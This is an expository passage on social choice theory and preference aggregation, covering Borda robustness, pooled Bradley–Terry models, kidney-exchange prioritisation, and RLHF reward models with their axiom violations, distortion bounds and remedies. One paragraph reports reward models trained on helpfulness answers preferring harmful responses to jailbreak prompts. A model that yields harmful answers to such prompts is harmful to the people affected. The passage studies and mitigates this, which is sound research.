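The study also left out the people who eat the food, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) objects more broadly to systems of this kind, arguing that combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control. The study's participants could decide how much poverty should matter compared with distance, but they could only choose between options that the researchers' software generated.

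Separate models also require many answers from each person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a version of the food data with 45 answers from each of 19 participants, and a kidney-allocation dataset with about 400 answers from each person. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia suggest that a pooled model could be more accurate for the food data.

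### Why Borda tolerates bad predictions

Lee and colleagues chose Borda partly because it is robust to inaccurate models. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues prove that Borda is likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true rankings. Procaccia (2026) explains in the lecture *Social Choice and AI* that this holds when the true Borda scores are far enough apart. Kahng and colleagues also prove that rules lack this robustness if they must order every pair of options as the majority does whenever those majority preferences form a consistent ranking.

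Suppose 51 members of a group rank the candidates Ana, Ben, Chloe, and 50 rank them Ben, Chloe, Ana. Ana comes first by majority vote because she beats each of the others by 51 to 50. If the model for one of her supporters wrongly puts Ben ahead of her, Ben comes first instead. Under Borda, Ben has 151 points and Ana 102, and the same error only changes this to 152 and 101. The Borda result is more stable, but Ana loses even though a majority ranks her first.

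The proof uses the Mallows model to represent prediction errors, with a separate random error for each voter. Borda's protection against these errors does not extend to errors that all the models share. If the researchers had left out an attribute that every participant cared about, such as whether a pantry has a refrigerator, all the models could be wrong in the same direction.

### Majority rule with random utilities

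A group can also apply majority rule directly to random utilities. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2002), in *A general concept of majority rule*, define the *net preference probability* of Ana over Ben as

$$NP_{AB} = P(U_A > U_B) - P(U_B > U_A)$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the utilities of a randomly drawn member. Ana has a strict majority over Ben if this number is positive. The definition requires no particular noise distribution, and the utilities of different alternatives may be correlated. It does not rule out the majority cycles described earlier.

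For Dina and Emil, the net probability is zero for every pair, so all three candidates tie. In the group of 101, it is 1/101 for Ana over Ben, 1/101 for Ana over Chloe, and 1 for Ben over Chloe. Majority rule uses only the signs of these numbers and puts Ana first. Borda in effect adds up each candidate's net probabilities and puts Ben first, because his unanimous win over Chloe outweighs his narrow loss to Ana.

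When individuals' answers vary, this definition counts draws of utility rather than people. In the committee of five, three members usually choose Ana, but Ben has the majority because a random answer from a random member favours him 65% of the time. This result is reasonable if the answers vary because members' tastes change, but if they vary because members make mistakes, most members actually prefer Ana.

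Regenwetter and colleagues reject the slips interpretation for social choice in general. They argue that the purpose of social choice is to combine preferences that truly vary, not to remove error, so treating utility as a true value plus noise is neither useful nor realistic. Azari Soufiani and colleagues follow the opposite tradition, which treats votes as noisy reports about a true ranking.

Their definition also allows for people who notice only large differences. If a person prefers one alternative only when its utility is higher by more than a threshold $t$, the net probability becomes

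$$NP_{AB} = P(U_A > U_B + t) - P(U_B > U_A + t).$$

The threshold can change the winner. Suppose three members rate Ana one point above Ben and two rate Ben five points above Ana. Ana wins three to two with no threshold, but if the threshold is two points, her three supporters count as indifferent and Ben wins two to zero. Regenwetter and colleagues report that such assumptions can also change the majority preferences inferred from real survey data. Few ballots or surveys record every pairwise comparison, so the analyst usually has to infer the majority from a model.

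### A distribution of utility functions

Neslo and Cooke (2011) argue in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion* that looking for a group's single utility function is "a fool's errand". People who disagree about a probability can come to agree by observing the world, but no observation gives them a reason to adopt the same utilities. Neslo and Cooke conclude that an analyst should instead estimate how utility functions are distributed across the group.

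Their method, probabilistic inversion, works as follows:

1. Draw a large number of utility functions at random. Each one represents an imaginary person.
2. Work out how each imaginary person would answer the survey.
3. Give more weight to those whose answers are too rare compared with the real survey, and less to those whose answers are too common.
4. Repeat this for each question in turn until the weighted answers match the real ones.

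In one example, 50%, 30% and 20% of real people choose the first, second and third of three alternatives, compared with 20%, 30% and 50% of the imaginary people. The analyst multiplies the weights of the imaginary people who chose the first by 2.5 and of those who chose the third by 0.4. Adjusting for a second question then changes the weighted shares to 44%, 29% and 27%, but after 17 rounds the answers to both questions match those of the real people. If no distribution can reproduce all the answers, a variant of the method finds the closest one by a suitable measure.

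Neslo and Cooke illustrate this with a survey about states of health. Six attributes, such as mobility and pain, each have three levels, which makes 729 possible states. Respondents ranked only 17 of them, in five overlapping groups of five. Some pairs appeared in two groups, so the analyst could see who reversed their own ranking. To test the model, Neslo and Cooke fit it to some of the results and check whether it predicts the rest.

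A health service could use a model of how preferences vary across a population to estimate what share of people would prefer one treatment's outcome to another's, even for health states that nobody ranked. It would still need a rule for deciding which treatment to fund. If 51% slightly prefer one outcome and 49% strongly prefer the other, majority rule favours the first. Adding up utilities may favour the second, but the service would have to justify measuring different people's utilities on a common scale.

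## Fitting one model to a whole group's answers

An analyst can fit a single pooled model to a group's answers and rank the alternatives by mean utility, instead of modelling each member separately and then holding a vote. This takes far fewer answers from each person because there is only one set of utilities to estimate.

Pooling suits noisy reports about the same fact, such as the rankings of pictures by their number of dots, because one worker's mistakes tend to cancel out another's. It is harder to justify when people want different things. In the earlier example, half the staff have weights of 4, 2 and 1 for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the other half have weights of 1, 2 and 4. A pooled Bradley–Terry model gives all three candidates the same utility, as if the staff were one indifferent person, although none of them is indifferent. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the noise in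 these models was meant to represent one decision maker's imprecise perception of utility, and they call applying the models to a group a "leap of faith".

The attribute model can represent some of this disagreement, but the analyst has to be careful about which number to rank by. The group's average utility for alternative $j$ is

$$\delta_j + \bar{x} B z_j^{\mathsf T}$$

where $\bar{x}$ lists the average attributes of the group's members. Ranking by the intrinsic utility $\delta$ alone gives the order of these averages only if the attributes are centred, which means subtracting the group's average from each person's attributes so that $\bar{x}$ is zero. In the earlier example, $\delta$ is 0 for Ana and Ben and −0.6 for Chloe, which puts Chloe last. But if half the staff are like Dina and half are like Emil, the average utilities are 1.45 for Ana, 1.55 for Ben and 1.65 for Chloe, which puts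 her first.

### Four axioms

Noothigattu and colleagues asked whether a pooled ranking is still reasonable when the group does not behave like one noisy person. They tested it against four axioms, or conditions that social choice theorists use to judge voting rules. Their results cover pairwise comparisons and a large class of models with independent, identically distributed noise, including Thurstone–Mosteller and Bradley–Terry.

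| Axiom | Requirement | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If Ana's results are better than Ben's against each other and against everyone else, she does not rank below him | Always satisfies it |
| Monotonicity | An extra answer for Ana over Ben never lowers Ana, or raises Ben, relative to any other candidate | Always satisfies it |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority preferences form a ranking, the model gives that ranking | Can violate it |
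| Separability | If Ana ranks above Ben in each of two datasets, she also does when the analyst combines them | Can violate it |

Pareto efficiency follows from fitting the model by maximum likelihood. If the fitted model gave Ben a higher utility than Ana despite her better results, swapping their utilities would make the data more probable, so the original utilities could not have been the maximum likelihood estimate.

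Monotonicity is harder to prove, because one new answer can change every estimate. The proof uses log-concavity, the same property that gives the likelihood a single peak. Suppose there are three candidates, the analyst fixes Ana's utility at zero, and Ana gains a win over Ben. Ben's estimate falls. The best estimate for Chloe also falls, because the comparisons between Ben and Chloe link their estimates, so Ana rises relative to both.

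### When the model overrules a majority

Suppose 100 people each compare all three pairs of candidates. Fifty-one rank them Ana, Ben, Chloe; 48 rank them Ben, Chloe, Ana; and one ranks them Chloe, Ben, Ana. Majority votes on each pair give the ranking Ana, Ben, Chloe, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's answers puts Ben first.

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
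| Ana over Ben | 51% | 33% |
| Ana over Chloe | 51% | 69% |
| Ben over Chloe | 99% | 81% |

To see why, we can set the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero. This shows that each candidate's predicted number of wins must equal the actual number:

$$\sum_{k \ne j} \frac{100}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \theta_k)}} = \text{wins}_j$$

The left-hand side is larger for candidates with higher utility, so when every pair has the same number of comparisons, the model ranks candidates by total wins. Ben has 148 wins (49 against Ana and 99 against Chloe), Ana has 102 and Chloe has 50.

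Noothigattu and colleagues prove that other common noise distributions can cause the same kind of violation. For three alternatives, they generated random majorities that all agreed with one ranking. The Thurstone–Mosteller model gave a different ranking 17.8% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model did so 16.6% of the time.

They don't consider this a serious defect because the model preserves a strong preference, here for Ben over Chloe, even if it has to override a majority elsewhere. If the model ranked Ana above Ben, and Ben far above Chloe, it would have to rank Ana even further above Chloe, which contradicts the 51–49 result.

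This reply is convincing if all the answers come from one person, because someone who chooses Ben over Chloe 99 times out of 100 probably sees a large difference between them. When the answers are pooled from different people, a 99 to 1 split shows only that 99 people agree, and they may not care much. Suppose Ana's 51 supporters get a utility of 10 from her, 1 from Ben and 0 from Chloe, while everyone else gets 2, 1 and 0 from their first, second and third choices. The average utilities are then 5.10 for Ana, 1.48 for Ben and 0.50 for Chloe, which is the same order as the majority ranking. The analyst can at least tell that something is wrong, because the fitted probabilities are about 18 percentage points off for every pair.

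Chloe also changes the result, even though she has no chance of winning. Without her, Ana would have beaten Ben 51 to 49. More candidates like Chloe would increase Ben's lead, since he would beat each of them 99 to 1. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of pooled models, in which adding similar options can change the winner.

Ana's supporters could exploit the same weakness. If 47 of them falsely said they preferred Chloe to Ben, Ben would drop to 101 wins and Ana would come first with 102. Monotonicity guarantees that choosing Chloe over Ben cannot hurt Chloe, but it doesn't stop these voters from using that choice to help Ana.

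The violation of separability has a similar cause. In one department, Ana beats Chloe 6 to 4 and Chloe beats Ben 100 to 1. In another, Ana again beats Chloe 6 to 4, but Ben beats Ana 100 to 1. Ana ranks above Chloe in both departments. In the combined data, Chloe's lopsided win over Ben and Ben's over Ana outweigh Ana's 12 to 8 lead over Chloe, so Chloe ranks above Ana. Noothigattu and colleagues consider the combined ranking sensible. Bradley–Terry can't violate separability if each dataset compares every pair equally often, because the analyst can then rank people by adding up their wins.

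### Deciding who gets a kidney

Noothigattu and colleagues illustrate pooling with a study of kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Several sets of swaps may allow the same number of transplants, so the exchange must choose between them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used a pooled Bradley–Terry model to break these ties.

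They first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which patient attributes should count. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 workers then compared eight fictional patients who differed in age, drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day), and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Each worker judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 answers in total.

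| Patient | Comparisons won | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

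Since everyone compared every pair, ranking the patients by weight gives the same order as ranking them by wins. The first weight is more than four times the second, which means only that participants usually chose the first patient. Freedman and colleagues warn that it does not mean saving that patient is four times as important.

In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the weights. With the weights, patients of the first type were nearly twice as likely to find a match as patients of the last type. The weights mainly affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those with a patient who has blood type O. Nearly equal weights in the same order gave similar results, so the uncertain size of the utilities hardly matters in this application.

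But the order matters a great deal, and a pooled model applies the same order every time. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), Freedman objects that participants sometimes preferred the third type of patient to the first, but that view never decides a case under a pooled model. She fitted a mixed logit model to the same answers. Whenever a new patient and donor join the exchange, her algorithm draws a new set of attribute weights from the fitted distribution and uses it to score the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. Minority views therefore decide some cases, as they do under random dictatorship.

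Freedman measured how highly the patients who received kidneys ranked under the drawn weights, on a scale from 1 (best) to 8. The median over 50 simulations was 3.24 for her method, 3.66 for the pooled model and 4.06 when all patients had equal priority. But this test favours her method, because she scored each match with the same weights that the algorithm used to choose it.

### Reward models for language models

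Developers of language models use pooled Bradley–Terry models in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a neural network, the reward model, to score responses so that the scores predict these choices. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The reward model does not account for who made each comparison.

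In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering, what instructions they received and their passing moods. They prove that if people compare all pairs of responses equally often, and the reward model can give any response any reward, it ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count, for the same reason as in the example with 148 wins.

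The Borda count gives the same order as average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each response's utility. The orders can differ when a few people care much more than the rest. In an example from the paper, a chatbot advises college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Suppose that reading about a grant for low-income students lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2 units, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons alone.

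Hidden context can also make a chatbot less safe. The researchers used a public dataset in which some people chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. They tested reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the helpfulness answers preferred the harmful response 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness answers and 25% for one trained on both.

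Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. One version uses the formula of the normal random utility model, with a separate mean and variance for each response. The developer can then score each response by the first percentile of its distribution, a pessimistic estimate that penalises responses that divide opinion. This reduced the 25% to 20% with normal distributions and to 13% with a more flexible kind. Accuracy at predicting which response people found more helpful fell only from 68% to 66%. The penalty would also apply to a harmless response that some people love and others dislike.

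### Overruling everyone

A reward model usually has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can violate even Pareto efficiency.

For example, a hiring committee might be choosing among three candidates. Ana has 12 years of experience and a skill score of 8, Ben has 7 years and a score of 8, and Chloe has 2 years and a score of 3. For 60% of the committee, a point of skill is worth two years of experience, so they rank the candidates Ana, Ben, Chloe. The other 40% prefer candidates with less experience and rank them Chloe, Ben, Ana. Nobody makes mistakes, so each pair of candidates splits the committee 60 to 40.

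Because Ana's lead over Ben looks the same as Ben's lead over Chloe, the fitted model makes the two gaps equal. The first gap comes from five years of experience and the second from five years of experience plus five points of skill, so they can be equal only if skill has a weight of zero. For the majority, Ben is much further ahead of Chloe than Ana is ahead of Ben, but their answers do not show this.

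Now David applies, with one year of experience and a skill score of 4. The majority prefer him to Chloe because of his skill, and the minority prefer him because he has less experience. The model still ranks him below Chloe, because it gives positive weight to experience and no weight to skill.

Asking the committee about David and Chloe may not fix this. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model can contradict a unanimous answer even when that answer is in the data. In their proof, the two alternatives are so similar that the comparison between them hardly affects the weights. If the model could give each candidate any utility, the analyst could improve the fit by swapping David's and Chloe's utilities, as in the earlier proof of Pareto efficiency. But in a linear model, moving David above Chloe requires changing the weights, which also changes the gaps between all the other candidates.

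The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and most other methods that minimise a convex measure of error. Linear models can also violate majority consistency. Ge and colleagues contrast this with the earlier result of Noothigattu and colleagues, which they say depends strongly on unequal numbers of comparisons. But every pair in the example with 148 wins has 100 comparisons, so unequal numbers aren't necessary.

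A neural network that learns its own features is more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed ones, so the theorem does not show how often real reward models contradict unanimous preferences. But according to Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that both violations can still occur with the added flexibility of a polynomial reward of limited degree. They also found that if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, the reward respects unanimous preferences but not necessarily majority preferences.

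### How much utility can a pooled model lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm by average utility. It uses the same model as the earlier guarantee for Borda winners, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by $\beta$. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose $\beta$ is 5, and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the others. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from every other response and 0 from the special one. The special response then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the first group nearly always chooses it and the second chooses it 38% of the time. The other responses also win half of theirs, so the data don't distinguish the special response,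 although its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with many possible responses and one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $\beta$ is 5. For RLHF without a penalty for changing the language model, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number, or 6.4, and that it is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. The guarantee for Borda winners in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, a later paper, lowers the 6.4 to 5.1.

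The loss can be much larger when the language model has to stay close to its original behaviour. Suppose $\beta$ is still 5 and there are three possible responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Chance of beating response 3 | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

If nearly all the comparisons involve response 3, the reward model gives response 2 a higher reward than response 1. This ranking matters if the language model almost never produced response 3 originally and the developer allows only limited changes, because the choice is then between the other two. RLHF then favours response 2, which has less than a sixth of response 1's average utility. The worst-case ratio between the two averages grows exponentially with $\beta$. In a similar example with a smaller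 minority, the ratio can be over 600 when $\beta$ is 10.

The results also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between the answers of two anonymous language models. The top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average, and the ranking can depend on which models the site compares. Gölz and colleagues find this dependence concerning because the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

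### Remedies and what they give up

Some remedies enforce the axioms directly. Ge and colleagues propose a rule based on Copeland scores, which count each candidate's majority wins. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring remaining candidate for which some linear reward can produce the order so far and agree with every unanimous preference. This satisfies Pareto efficiency and majority consistency but not separability. The rule also treats a 51 to 49 majority the same as a 99 to 1 majority, and it assumes that a weighted sum of the features can describe each person's ranking.

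Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a separate bonus or penalty to each response's linear reward, using the smallest total adjustment that satisfies both axioms. In the hiring example, a bonus for David could lift him above Chloe. But the adjustments exist only for responses that people have already compared, so a developer has to score new ones with the linear part alone, which may still violate the axioms. They therefore designed a second version to also keep the linear part's violations low. On one real dataset, it had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

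They also describe a 2025 method by Xiao and colleagues that weights the Bradley–Terry loss according to which response most people prefer. It satisfies both axioms, but only if the reward model can assign any reward to any response. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the same work for the result that ordinary RLHF satisfies majority consistency when only one person judges each pair. That person's answer then counts as the majority, so if one randomly chosen person from the group of 100 compared Ana and Ben, the "majority" would favour Ben 49% of the time.

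Other remedies replace the reward model. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a probability distribution over responses that no other permitted distribution beats more than half the time. Without a limit on how far the language model can change, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one alternative beats each of the others by majority vote, the rule always selects it. Otherwise, it may choose at random. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank the colours blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue. The Borda count selects red, while maximal lotteries selects blue, the first choice of the majority.

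Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the unavoidable level given by the formula above, no matter which pairs people compare or how closely the language model must stay to its original behaviour. This is a much stronger guarantee than RLHF has. But in the group of 100, Nash learning would always choose Ana, the last choice of 49 people. It also violates monotonicity, according to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

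Kim and colleagues want each response to appear roughly in proportion to the number of people who like it best. Random dictatorship would do this exactly, but people's first choices can't always be worked out from pairwise data. If half of a group rank the candidates Ana, Ben, Chloe and the other half Chloe, Ben, Ana, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank them Ben, Ana, Chloe and the other half Chloe, Ana, Ben, but in that case nobody ranks Ana first.

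The data still limit each candidate's share of first choices, which cannot exceed their share of the votes in any pair. In the group of 100, at most 51 people can rank Ana first, at most 49 Ben and at most 1 Chloe. Since the shares must add up to 100, Ana has 50 or 51 and Ben has 48 or 49. Kim and colleagues' method uses such limits to choose probabilities that are roughly proportional, and it satisfies both Pareto efficiency and monotonicity. However, Ana would win only about half the time, even though she beats both rivals by majority vote. The developer can change a setting to favour the majority winner more strongly, but this makes the probabilities less proportional.

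A developer who can choose the questions may be able to avoid the loss of average utility altogether. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with approximately the highest average utility, if everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the developer asks each person to compare two responses that differ in a random direction in the space of features, and records the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one. On average, this direction points the same way as the person's weights, so averaging over many people gives the direction of the group's average weights.

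This does not contradict Gölz and colleagues, whose result covers any pattern of utilities and assumes the developer cannot choose the questions freely. The 2026 method also assumes that everyone's list of weights has the same overall length, so someone who cares deeply about the responses counts no more than someone who hardly cares. It also requires the developer to be able to produce pairs of responses that differ in any chosen direction.

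One comparison per person cannot show how unequally a response's benefits are spread. The paper proves that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. One comparison is also enough if people answer only when their preference is strong. With that distribution, the developer could favour a response that everyone finds fairly useful over one that is slightly more useful on average but useless to many people.
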